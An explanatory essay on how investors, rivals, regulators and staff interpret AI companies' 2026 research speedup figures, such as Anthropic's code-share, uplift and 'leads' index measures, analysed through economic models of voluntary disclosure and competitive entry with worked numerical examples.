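# How investors, rivals, regulators and staff read the same AI speedup claim, and what companies disclose as a result

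## What a speedup claim says and who acts on it

Companies that develop AI now use it for part of the work, such as writing code and running experiments. A speedup claim is a company's statement of how much this has accelerated its AI research and development, by whatever measure the company chooses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both published such figures in 2026. Investors, competitors, regulators and the companies' own staff read these figures and want different things, and their responses can help or hurt the company.

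Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published by the company's in-house institute in June 2026, contains three prominent speedup claims. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people across the research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as they would have without AI.

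### Code share, uplift and acceleration

The 80% figure is the share of code written by Claude, and it doesn't measure how much code was produced. If engineers had Claude write four fifths of their code but merged the same amount as before, the share would be 80% and output would be unchanged. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no human typed either. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

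The 8 compares code volume over time, but the essay is inconsistent about the starting point. The introduction compares today's engineers with those of 2021–2025, while the body gives 2024. This matters somewhat because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began climbing in 2025, so an average that includes 2025 is a higher baseline. If output in 2025 was, say, double the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and the multiple would fall from 8 to about 6.7. Anthropic acknowledges a bigger problem, which is that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

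The figure of 4 is an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more a worker produces with AI than the same worker would without it. Respondents had to imagine their output without AI, since nobody observes it. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought hard about biases or the wording of the question, and that earlier research by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

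The company's line count gives 8 and its poll gives 4, partly because the poll asked only about projects that people would have been working on regardless. The line count includes all projects. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a human four years, and Anthropic cites it as something that otherwise wouldn't have happened. All of that code counts toward the 8, but very little of it should affect the 4. The two methods also covered different groups (engineers in one case, research staff in the other) and used different baselines, since a 2024 baseline already includes some AI use.

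An acceleration factor, the rate of AI progress now divided by the rate in some earlier reference period, differs from all three. Uplift compares the same day with and without AI, while an acceleration factor reflects everything that changed between the two periods, including larger computing budgets and more staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's outside estimate of this factor for Anthropic was about 2.

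A large uplift in one kind of work can coexist with a small acceleration factor, because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also invokes. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time needed to get a research result, AI makes it 8 times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The time needed falls to 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 of what it was, so results arrive about 2.1 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, they would arrive only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already met one such limit in human code review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which is that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

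The essay also reports results that a hurried reader could easily mistake for speedup claims. When Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training code of a small AI model, Claude Mythos Preview reaches about 52 times the starting speed, compared with about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Another test used 129 moments that Anthropic picked because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude judged the model's proposed next step better than the human's 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

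### An index of who leads the work

In September 2026 the company moved away from counting code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first of these produced the headline: Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from under 1% in February. (The Reuters report that ran as KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* has the starting point as 1% in March.)

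IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The ratings use a 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI, a research group that had published its own list of over sixty AI research tasks rated on the same scale. At level 4, "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while humans supervise. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Claude did not reach in any of the work Anthropic measured.

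How much a reader can conclude from the 26% is affected by two things: Anthropic's own model did the grading, and the index counts only tasks rated "leads" or higher. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, so roughly two thirds of it was exactly one step below "leads". A modest improvement across many of those tasks could move a lot of them up to "leads" at once, and the index would rise sharply even though no single task had changed much. This may partly explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The index also doesn't measure speed, so a task that Claude leads might take as long as it did before.

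Readers quickly lose these distinctions. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, quoted that sentence accurately but opened by telling Fortune readers that the agents produce more than three days of research *output* per human day. Effort is an input, and OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), lists agent usage under inputs when it sorts the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs.

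### What each reader can do

| Reader | Possible response to a high figure | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Pay more for shares, or worry about the computing bill | Usually a gain |
| Rivals | Copy the methods and spend more, or give up the race | Usually a loss |
| Regulators | Demand reports, safeguards or human involvement | A loss, unless the rules also hold back rivals |
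| Staff and recruits | Join for the tools, or doubt that the job will last | Either |

Investors have the simplest reading of a speedup claim. Faster research suggests better products sooner, which should raise the value of the company's shares. But the same disclosures can reveal expenses that shareholders may dislike, even if recruits see them as a generous tool budget. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and that researchers at the 90th percentile were using upwards of $7,000 a day.

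A company that discloses a speedup risks what economists call a proprietary cost, the loss it suffers when someone other than investors, in this case a rival, acts on the disclosure. Anthropic acts as though this cost is real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of its most informative evidence, and Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." It let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. This suggests Anthropic considers evidence about how the work gets done more dangerous to disclose than the overall finding, though a competitor can still learn from a finding alone that an approach is worth the money.

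Regulators have more options. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, policymakers could use automation data to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Most of these measures would burden the company that supplied the number, but it may still welcome them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes that the September measures appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and that they were meant to help bring one about. According to the June essay, Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company that takes this position can gain from a figure that alarms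 officials, provided the resulting rules bind all developers.

The news is also mixed for staff, and it bears on their own jobs. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They also found that the same employees produced more as they took up new tools. These findings could reasonably encourage an experienced engineer to apply and discourage a new graduate.

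Publishing a high speedup figure can help or hurt a company even when everyone reads it correctly, because the company bears the combined effect of these reactions. In an invented example, a company that publishes a figure loses 4 units of value through rivals' responses and 3 through regulators', and gains 1 through easier hiring. If it is about to raise money and the figure improves its terms by 10, it comes out 4 ahead. A second company has made the same progress and publishes the same figure, but it has enough cash for two years, so better terms are worth only 2 to it now and it ends up 4 behind.

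### Why silence usually fails with one reader

The standard economic model of this choice describes voluntary disclosure in a much simpler setting, where no rule requires a company to publish information and it can stay silent but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that companies in this position tend to disclose what they know, a result economists call unraveling.

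Suppose a company is worth 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether its research is slow, moderate or fast. The company knows its speed, but investors consider the three equally likely.

1. If every type stays silent, investors can only pay the average, so they price silence at 2.
2. The company worth 3 loses by this. It publishes its figure and gets 3.
3. Investors now know that a silent company is worth 1 or 2, and they lower the price of silence to 1.5.
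4. That is too little for the company worth 2, which publishes as well.
5. Only the company worth 1 remains silent. Investors work this out and pay it 1.

A company worth 2 can foresee these steps and publish on the first day. The argument works with any number of types, because in any silent group whose members differ in value, the best company is worth more than the group's average and would rather publish. If the same assumptions held for AI companies, investors could treat a company that published nothing about its acceleration as the slowest type.

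The result assumes that there is one audience, that disclosure costs nothing, that the audience knows the company has the facts, and that the company cannot lie. The last two assumptions are doubtful for speedup claims. A company that tells no lies can still choose whether to report a code share of 80%, a multiple of 8 or an uplift of 4, and outsiders can seldom check the figure it picks. Anthropic plans to give third-party evaluators inside access to monitor its measures, which would help.

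On whether companies have the facts, METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. Suppose investors see an even chance that a company has no reliable figure, and that such companies are worth 2 on average. Companies worth 2 or 3 still publish when they have a figure. But three out of four silent companies now have nothing to report, so investors value a silent company at (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75, and a company worth 1 does better by staying silent.

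A second audience, such as rivals or regulators, breaks the first two assumptions together because its response makes disclosure costly. Suppose that response costs a company 0.75 if it publishes. The company worth 3 still publishes, since it gets 2.25 rather than the 2 it would get by staying silent. Investors then value silent companies at 1.5, as before, but the company worth 2 would get only 1.25 by publishing, so it stays silent and the unraveling stops halfway. Economists call this outcome partial disclosure, but it isn't the only possible one. If investors had started out convinced that only the worst companies stay silent, they would have valued silent companies at 1, and the middle company would have done better by publishing. When disclosure is costly, what companies publish can therefore depend on what investors expected them to publish.

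A flat cost of 0.75 is also too simple, because rivals and regulators, like investors, notice silence. If investors infer that a silent company is slow and value it less, a regulator can infer the same and leave it alone.

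## Raising money while a competitor decides whether to enter

A possible competitor also draws conclusions from a company's silence, and these may be the opposite of what the company wants investors to conclude. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models this problem with an incumbent, which already sells in a market, and an entrant, which is deciding whether to join it.

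1. The incumbent learns whether conditions are favorable or unfavorable. Nobody else knows.
2. It publishes this information truthfully or stays silent.
3. Investors put a price on the incumbent, using what it published or what they infer from its silence.
4. The entrant, which has seen the same thing, enters or stays out. Entry pays only if conditions are favorable.

For an AI company, the private information would be how much AI has sped up its research. The entrant might be a large technology company deciding whether to build its own frontier research group. A high figure would please investors but encourage that company to enter, and a low one would do the opposite.

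*Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) later summarised the main result. The incumbent with bad news has the strongest reason to publish, because bad news discourages entry. When keeping entrants out matters enough, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone and outsiders' beliefs match what companies do. Unraveling then happens in reverse, with companies that have bad news disclosing first and outsiders taking silence as a sign of good news.

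### A worked example

A simplified version with invented numbers shows when silence survives. The incumbent is either strong or weak.

| Incumbent | Worth without entry | Worth after entry | Entrant's profit from entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Weak | 60 | 40 | −15 |

If the entrant puts the chance of "strong" at *p*, its expected payoff from entering is 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.6.

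The incumbent's owner needs cash and sells a share *a* of the company at the market price. The owner's total payoff is *a* times the company's market value plus (1 − *a*) times its real value. An owner who needs more cash sells a larger share, and so cares more about today's price and less about the company's real value.

Suppose outsiders initially think the company is equally likely to be strong or weak, and both types stay silent. The entrant stays out because 0.5 is below the 0.6 needed for entry, and investors pay the average of 100 and 60, which is 80. If the strong company's owner sells a share *a*, the owner gets 80*a* + 100(1 − *a*) = 100 − 20*a*. This is at least 80, while publishing would bring the entrant in and leave the owner with 70, so the strong company stays silent. The weak company's owner gets 60 + 20*a* from silence and 60 from publishing, so it has no reason to publish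 either, and silence is an equilibrium for any *a*.

Suppose the starting belief is 0.7 instead and nothing else changes. If both types are silent, the entrant comes in, and investors pay 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61. The weak company's owner then gets 40 + 21*a*, which is less than the 60 from publishing unless *a* is above about 0.95. So the weak company publishes its bad news, and the entrant stays out. A silent company must then be strong, and the entrant comes in just as if it had published.

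The strong company wouldn't have wanted to stay silent like the weak one anyway. The entrant would come in regardless, and the strong company's owner would get only 70 − 9*a*, because investors would price in some chance that the company was weak.

This outcome holds as long as *a* is below two thirds. With a bigger sale, the weak company's owner would rather keep quiet, let investors mistake the company for a strong one, and sell at 70, even though the competitor then enters. Once *a* reaches three quarters, the strong company can instead be the one that publishes, to get a proper price, while the weak one stays silent.

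The strong company has the same figure to report whether the starting belief is 0.5 or 0.7, but its silence is worth 30 − 20*a* to the owner at 0.5 and nothing at 0.7. An AI company has little control over that starting belief, which depends partly on what other companies have published. Every high speedup claim from one laboratory could therefore make silence less useful to the next. If outsiders already assume that AI is speeding up research everywhere, the companies with most to gain from publishing may be those where AI isn't speeding up research.

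### How much the company needs to sell

The size of the sale made no difference to the strong company at the 0.5 belief because entry was so damaging. Suppose instead that entry does less harm and leaves the strong company worth 90. Silence still gives its owner 100 − 20*a*, but publishing now gives 90, so the owner prefers to publish once *a* is above one half.

An owner selling 30% of the company gets 94 by staying silent, while one selling 60% gets 88. Either would get 90 by publishing. The owner selling 60% therefore publishes, accepting a competitor to avoid selling most of the company too cheaply.

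For sales between a quarter and a half of the company, the outcome again depends on what investors expect. If the owner of a strong company sells 40%, publishing gets them 90. When investors expect every company to be silent, they value a silent company at 80, and the strong company's owner gets 92 by staying silent, so the company has no reason to publish. When investors expect strong companies to publish, they treat a silent company as weak and value it at 60. Silence would then leave the strong company's owner with 84, so the company publishes. Whether publishing a high figure helps or hurts a company therefore depends on what outsiders already believe, how they interpret silence, and how much money the company needs.

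*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the accounting literature, gives practical reasons for a manager to care about today's share price. The company may plan to issue more shares or use them to pay for an acquisition. It may also find it hard to reward a manager for value that appears only after he has left.

Matsuno finds a similar pattern in a later model, where a leading company can publish its production plan before a follower acts. A leader that cares about the long run publishes only when demand is low, while one that cares about the short run may publish over a range of demand levels.

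When the strong company publishes and the weak one stays silent, disclosure is partial, but with only two types, silence reveals that a company is weak. Feltham and Xie (1992), in *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types*, extended the 1990 game to a continuous range of possible news and gave the entrant private information about its own cost of entry. They also found partial disclosure, again because managers want investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. The continuous range fits an AI company better, since its speedup could take any value.

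### Which outcome to expect

The original example, with the strong company worth 70 after entry, has a second equilibrium at the 0.5 belief. Suppose outsiders are convinced that any silent company is strong. A weak company that stayed silent would attract entry and sell its shares at 70, leaving its owner with 40 + 30*a*. If *a* is below two thirds, that is less than the 60 it gets by publishing, so it publishes. The strong company gets 70 either way. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium, although both types would be better off if everyone stayed silent.

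Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, offer a way to choose between such outcomes. In their model, a company with private information proposes a financing contract that both investors and a competitor see, so the contract itself can convey that information to both. A funding round could likewise reveal something about a laboratory's progress even if the laboratory published no speedup figure.

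Gertner and colleagues' main result is that the reasonable equilibria are those that give the company the highest expected gross profit, calculated before it learns its own type. Gross profit depends on what the competitor does after seeing the contract. One way to understand this is that when investors pay a fair price on average, whatever a strong company loses by selling too cheaply, a weak one gains by charging too much. These gains and losses cancel out across types, but the harm done by a competitor doesn't. Often, all the reasonable equilibria are pooling ones, in which different types offer the same contract and outsiders can't tell them apart. Earlier work had concentrated on equilibria in which each type reveals itself.

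The same test can be applied to the worked example, though the companies there publish facts instead of designing contracts.

| Starting belief in "strong" | Average value if both types stay silent | Average value if outsiders know the type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 67 |

By this test, silence is better at 0.5, because an entrant that can't tell which company is strong stays out altogether. Disclosure is better at 0.7, because the entrant would come in even without it, and disclosing at least keeps the entrant away from the weak company.

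The test also shows that when the strong company is worth 90 after entry, disclosure is worth less on average than silence (75 against 80 at the 0.5 belief). An owner selling 60% of a strong company still publishes, because doing so gains the owner 2. The owner of a weak company then loses the 12 it would have made by selling overpriced shares. An owner who did not yet know the company's type would have promised to stay silent. Verrecchia describes this as a common problem in the literature, since letting managers decide after they have seen the information is often less efficient than committing to a policy beforehand.

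Borrowing instead of selling shares could also remove the conflict. An owner who sells 60% at a price of 80 raises 48. Suppose both types borrow the 48 instead and say nothing. The entrant stays out, and even a weak company is worth 60, so lenders face no risk and charge nothing extra. The strong company's owner gets the full 100 and has no reason to publish and get 90. Silence cost this owner money in a share sale because investors had to guess at the company's value, which lenders who are sure of repayment don't need to do. This only works if the weak company borrows on the same terms, because the competitor can also see the contract and could otherwise tell the two types apart.

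### News about the market and news about the company

A speedup claim might be good news for investors but not for the entrant, unlike the news discussed so far. It could mean that AI is now good at research for anyone who uses it, which would encourage entry. Or it could mean that one company has learned to use AI unusually well, which would make that company harder to compete with. An outsider can't tell which is true from Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code per engineer.

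Orhun (2011), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, treats market demand and the incumbent's production costs as separate pieces of private information held by the incumbent. Each can be high or low, so there are four types of incumbent. The incumbent publishes both facts or neither. The potential entrant then learns its own cost of entry, which is random, and enters if it expects to earn more than that cost. High demand attracts the entrant and a low-cost incumbent deters it, so entry is most attractive when demand and the incumbent's costs are both high.

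In an invented example, the four types are equally likely and the chance of entry rises in proportion to the profit the entrant expects. If the entrant knew the type, the chance of entry would be:

- 40% with high demand and high costs
- 25% with high demand and low costs
- 20% with low demand and high costs
- 5% with low demand and low costs

If all four companies stayed silent, each would face the average, 22.5%. Both low-demand companies would do better by publishing, so they publish. The other two would then face 32.5% if they stayed silent. That is more than the high-demand, low-cost company would face if it published, so it publishes too. The high-demand, high-cost company faces 40% whether it publishes or not. Orhun proves that this is the only equilibrium in which companies don't choose at random, and that the result doesn't depend on a particular form of competition after entry.

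In this version, only the incumbent cares how profitable it is. Orhun then adds lenders. If the loan is safe, they don't care either, and every type of incumbent still reveals itself. The outcome can change when the loan is risky. In the extended model, the incumbent defaults if the entrant comes in, and the lenders take whatever the incumbent earns. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium under some conditions, but a second equilibrium can appear in which the two high-cost types stay silent and borrow on the same terms, while the two low-cost types publish.

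To see why, suppose each company must borrow 51. The low-demand, high-cost company earns 60 if the competitor stays out and 20 if it enters. The high-demand, high-cost company earns 100 if the competitor stays out and 50 if it enters. The chances of entry are those given above, so each company faces a 30% chance of entry if both stay silent. Lenders ask for a repayment that lets them break even on average.

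| Company | Chance of entry | Repayment if there is no entry | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, high cost, publishes | 20% | 58.75 | 1.0 |
| Low demand, high cost, silent | 30% | 57.86 | 1.5 |
| High demand, high cost, publishes | 40% | 51.67 | 29.0 |
| High demand, high cost, silent | 30% | 57.86 | 29.5 |

Silence helps both companies for different reasons. The low-demand company is more likely to face a new competitor but borrows more cheaply, because lenders think it may be the more profitable one. The high-demand company pays more for its loan but is less likely to attract a competitor. An outsider who sees an AI company raise risky debt without publishing a speedup figure therefore can't tell whether the company is hiding slow progress from its lenders or fast progress from its competitors.

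### Customers, and how far the entry game reaches

More disclosure doesn't always make society better off in these games. In the first example, at a belief of 0.5, forcing companies to publish brings in the entrant whenever the incumbent is strong. The incumbent loses 30 and the entrant gains 10, so the rule helps overall only if customers gain more than 20 from the extra competition. At a belief of 0.7, publication keeps the entrant out when the incumbent is weak. That saves the two companies a combined 35, but customers lose a second supplier.

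A disclosure rule can also change how a company behaves. *The effects of disclosure policy on risk management incentives and market entry* (Hoang and Ruckes, 2014) studies an entrant that judges a market by the incumbent's profits. The incumbent protects itself against random shocks when outsiders can't see whether it has done so, and its profits are then a good guide to the market. If outsiders can see this, the incumbent deliberately takes more risk so that the entrant learns less from its profits. Entry falls and the incumbent earns more, but society is worse off. An AI company that had to explain how it measured its speedup might have a similar reason to choose a noisy measure.

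How well this fits AI depends on whether any competitors could still be persuaded to stay out. Darrough acknowledges that the 1990 model's design gives entry deterrence disproportionate importance. Bad news is so useful in the model because the potential entrant can decide not to enter. A company considering its first large AI research program could be in that position, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already entered and aren't likely to leave because one of them reports a disappointing quarter. Verrecchia notes that studies of entry have linked greater competition to more disclosure, while studies of companies that are already producing have linked it to less.

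## What a speedup figure tells rivals already in the race

The companies most likely to study a speedup figure already compete with the one that published it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's own service. Many more developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All of these companies have already entered the race, but they still have to decide how much to spend on computing, staff and automated research, and a rival's figure could raise or lower that spending.

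Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, though the estimated lag depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in its comparison, 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach the same level. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose data developers can't see. All these estimates compare released models, so they miss any lead that a company keeps in-house.

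### Which parts of the entry game survive

An established rival might respond to a disappointing figure by spending a little less on automating research. It also knows how much AI has sped up its own research, so it relies less on what others publish than an outsider does.

New laboratories still have to decide whether to enter the race. Cai (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that the two original technical co-leads of Google's Gemini model had left to found a startup. Founders like these usually need investors. A high speedup figure from an established company could help them if investors conclude that a small team can now do more, or hurt them if investors conclude that the leaders are too far ahead to catch.

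A state-backed entrant is harder to deter. In the earlier worked example, the entrant gains 10 if the incumbent is strong and loses 15 if it is weak, so it enters when it puts the chance of "strong" above 0.6. Suppose a government values having its own laboratory at 6, whatever the market is like. The threshold then falls to 0.36. At a starting belief of 0.5, the entrant now enters if the incumbent publishes nothing, but still stays out if the incumbent publishes bad news. If the government values the laboratory at more than 15, the entrant enters whatever the incumbent publishes.

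Open-weight models let a newcomer enter the race cheaply by starting from a downloaded model that is only months behind the best. Trying to close the remaining gap is expensive, so the newcomer must decide how much effort to put into it, if any, much as established companies do.

### Discouraging a rival while helping it

*The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (Jansen, 2005) models two companies that already compete and sell the same product. One has a new process that may have cut its production cost, and only that company knows whether it did. It can publish the truth or stay silent. Both companies then choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. For an AI company, the low cost would represent research that AI has made much cheaper.

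Publishing a low cost leads the rival to expect an efficient competitor and produce less. But the rival also picks up some of the new process, which lowers its own cost and leads it to produce more. Jansen uses κ for the share of the cost advantage that the rival gains, from 0 if it learns nothing it can use to 1 if it can copy everything.

A rival's output responds twice as much to a cut in its own cost as to an equal cut in its competitor's, so a leak of half the advantage cancels the discouragement. The discouragement is weaker if the rival already suspects that the company is efficient. If the rival puts the chance that a silent company is efficient at *q*, an efficient company gains by publishing only when κ, the share of its advantage that leaks, is below ½(1 − *q*).

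In an invented example, the price is 100 minus total output, the old cost is 40, and the new process lowers it to 10 if it works. The rival initially thinks success and failure equally likely. If the efficient company publishes, the results are:

| Spillover κ | Rival's cost | Rival's output | Efficient company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 12 | 1,521 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 18 | 1,296 |
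| 0.8 | 16 | 26 | 1,024 |

If the company stays silent, it earns 1,406 when the rival still considers both costs equally likely, and 1,225 when the rival assumes that the process failed. So it should publish at a spillover of 0.1 and stay silent at 0.8, however the rival interprets silence. At 0.4, it should publish if the rival expects efficient companies to publish, because the rival would then take silence as a sign of failure, and stay silent if the rival expects silence.

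Jansen's general result has the same three parts. If *p* is the initial chance that the process worked, efficient companies always publish when κ is below ½(1 − *p*) and never publish when it is above ½. In between, they can always publish, never publish, or publish some of the time. A company whose process failed has no reason to publish, since that would only encourage the rival. In the entry game, by contrast, the company with bad news had the strongest reason to disclose it.

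A company would publish less if it had to choose a policy before knowing whether its process worked. At a spillover of 0.2, an efficient company earns 1,444 by publishing and 1,406 by staying silent. But if efficient companies publish, the rival can identify the inefficient ones, whose profit falls from 506 to 400. Averaged over both possibilities, a company earns 956 if it commits to silence and 922 if it commits to publishing. Companies might make such commitments through a trade association, and Jansen concludes that antitrust authorities should often forbid them, because consumers tend to gain from disclosure. An agreement among AI companies on which research figures to publish could raise the same concern.

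### Private advantages and shared conditions

Jansen's result depends on companies competing by choosing how much to produce and on the news being about costs. Darrough compares this case with three others, again for two established companies. The table shows what a company with good news would want its rival to know.

| Good news about | Companies choose quantities | Companies choose prices |
|---|---|---|
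| Its own costs | Publish, so the rival produces less | Hide, or the rival cuts its price |
| Demand for both companies' products | Hide, or the rival produces more | Publish, so the rival raises its price |

Investors like good news in all four cases, so a company that needs money has conflicting incentives only in the two "hide" cases. Even then, it may be unable to stay silent. Under quantity competition, a company discloses virtually all demand news if its rival knows it has the information. Under price competition, whether it discloses its costs depends on how similar the products are. In Darrough's numerical example, a company publishes its costs 99.8% of the time when the products are loose substitutes, but less than 5% of the time when they are nearly identical. It tends to publish bad news, because a rival that expects it to have high costs will keep prices up.

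According to Darrough, the important distinction is between news about one company and news about conditions that both share, so the labels "cost" and "demand" shouldn't be taken too literally. A speedup that only one laboratory can achieve belongs in the table's first row, while one available to anyone with a good model is closer to the second, even though it concerns costs.

AI companies also compete in both ways. Ordering computing capacity well in advance resembles choosing a quantity, while companies selling access to similar open-weight models compete largely on price. A frontier laboratory with a unique speedup might therefore want its peers to know about it, while a seller of nearly identical models would keep the same advantage quiet. In *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, Matsuno (2024) also finds less disclosure when products are more alike.

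### What a rival learns from a bare number

A rival could learn from a speedup figure that the acceleration is possible, how large the leader's advantage is, or how the leader achieved the speedup. A number alone is most useful as evidence that the acceleration is possible. A rival that believes Anthropic's 80% code share learns that AI can write most of a frontier laboratory's code, and may then fund work it would otherwise have thought hopeless. In Jansen's terms this is a small spillover, because the rival avoids only some doubt and failed experiments.

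Rivals can move quickly once they have seen something work. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months later, though R1 didn't catch up with closed models. This is weak evidence of how rivals respond to an announcement alone, since DeepSeek could study a working product and may have started work before o1-preview came out.

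The size of the lead is much harder to infer, because even an acceleration factor measures only the leader's pace. Suppose a follower is three months behind and still works at the old pace, while the leader has reached a factor of 2. In a year the leader does 24 months of work at the old pace and the follower does 12, so the gap grows from 3 months of work to 15. If the follower has also reached 2, the gap stays at 3 months of work, which the follower can now do in six weeks. The leader's published figure is the same in both cases. The follower can tell which case applies because it knows its own pace, but most investors can't.

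By the same arithmetic, a shorter lag doesn't prove that followers are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to about 2–3.5 months more recently, but some of that fall could reflect faster progress by everyone.

Rivals learn almost nothing about a company's methods from a speedup figure alone. Information about methods is probably the most valuable kind to them, and Anthropic kept it out of METR's report. With so little spillover to rivals, a company in Jansen's model publishes, provided they still doubt that its research is fast. If they already think this is 90% likely, the spillover below which the company is sure to publish falls from 0.25 to 0.05. A well-known leader may therefore gain little from discouraging its rivals further, while even a small hint about its methods could still help them.

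### Testing disclosure with students

In *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998) tested how people behave in this kind of competition. They recruited 96 students, nearly all from business or economics, and paid them according to their profits. Half acted as managers and half as competitors, and the researchers formed new pairs in each of 16 rounds. Each unit was equally likely to cost 2, 4 or 6 to make, and the price was 20 minus the pair's total output. A manager who knew the cost could reveal it truthfully or send a question mark. The competitor then decided how much to produce.

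In one experiment, the manager and the competitor had the same cost, but the competitor learned it only if the manager revealed it. In the other, the uncertain cost applied only to the manager. The researchers also varied the chance that the manager knew the cost, from 70% to 100%. When that chance was below 100%, theory predicted that managers would hide a low shared cost or a high private cost, because learning of either would encourage the competitor.

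| Cost the manager saw | Revealed when shared | Revealed when private |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 57% | 52% |
| 6 | 81% | 42% |

The shared-cost results broadly fit the theory. Managers revealed bad news more often than good. On average, competitors produced 0.66 units more after learning that the cost was 2, and 0.51 fewer after learning that it was 6, than when they saw a question mark.

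With private costs, the news had no statistically significant effect on either side. The underlying model implies that a competitor who learned the manager's cost was 2 should have cut output by about one unit or more, but the average cut was 0.29 units.

A shared cost is like AI speeding up research for everyone, whether or not rivals have noticed, while a private cost is closer to one company's lead. The experiments therefore support the idea that good news about shared conditions encourages rivals, but not that evidence of a lead discourages them. They are a limited guide to AI companies because each had only 24 managers, paid them about $25 on average, and included no investors to impress.

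Managers also stayed silent more often than theory predicts. In theory, they reveal everything when competitors know for certain that they have the information, but in both experiments they did so only 38% of the time. Ackert and colleagues note that earlier experiments with investors but no competitor had supported the prediction of full disclosure when managers were known to have the information.

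### Google's response to Anthropic

No public evidence shows a rival changing its plans because of a speedup claim. The closest case is Google in 2026. McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In February, Google's finance chief put Google's share at around 50%. By April, Google had formed a special team to make its models better at long programming tasks.

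heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* sets the two percentages side by side, but describes a different trigger, a growing belief inside Google DeepMind that Anthropic's coding tools were better. The memo from Google co-founder Sergey Brin that The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* quotes also refers to a gap in what the models could do. Google didn't need Anthropic's code share to find that gap, since it could compare the products directly.

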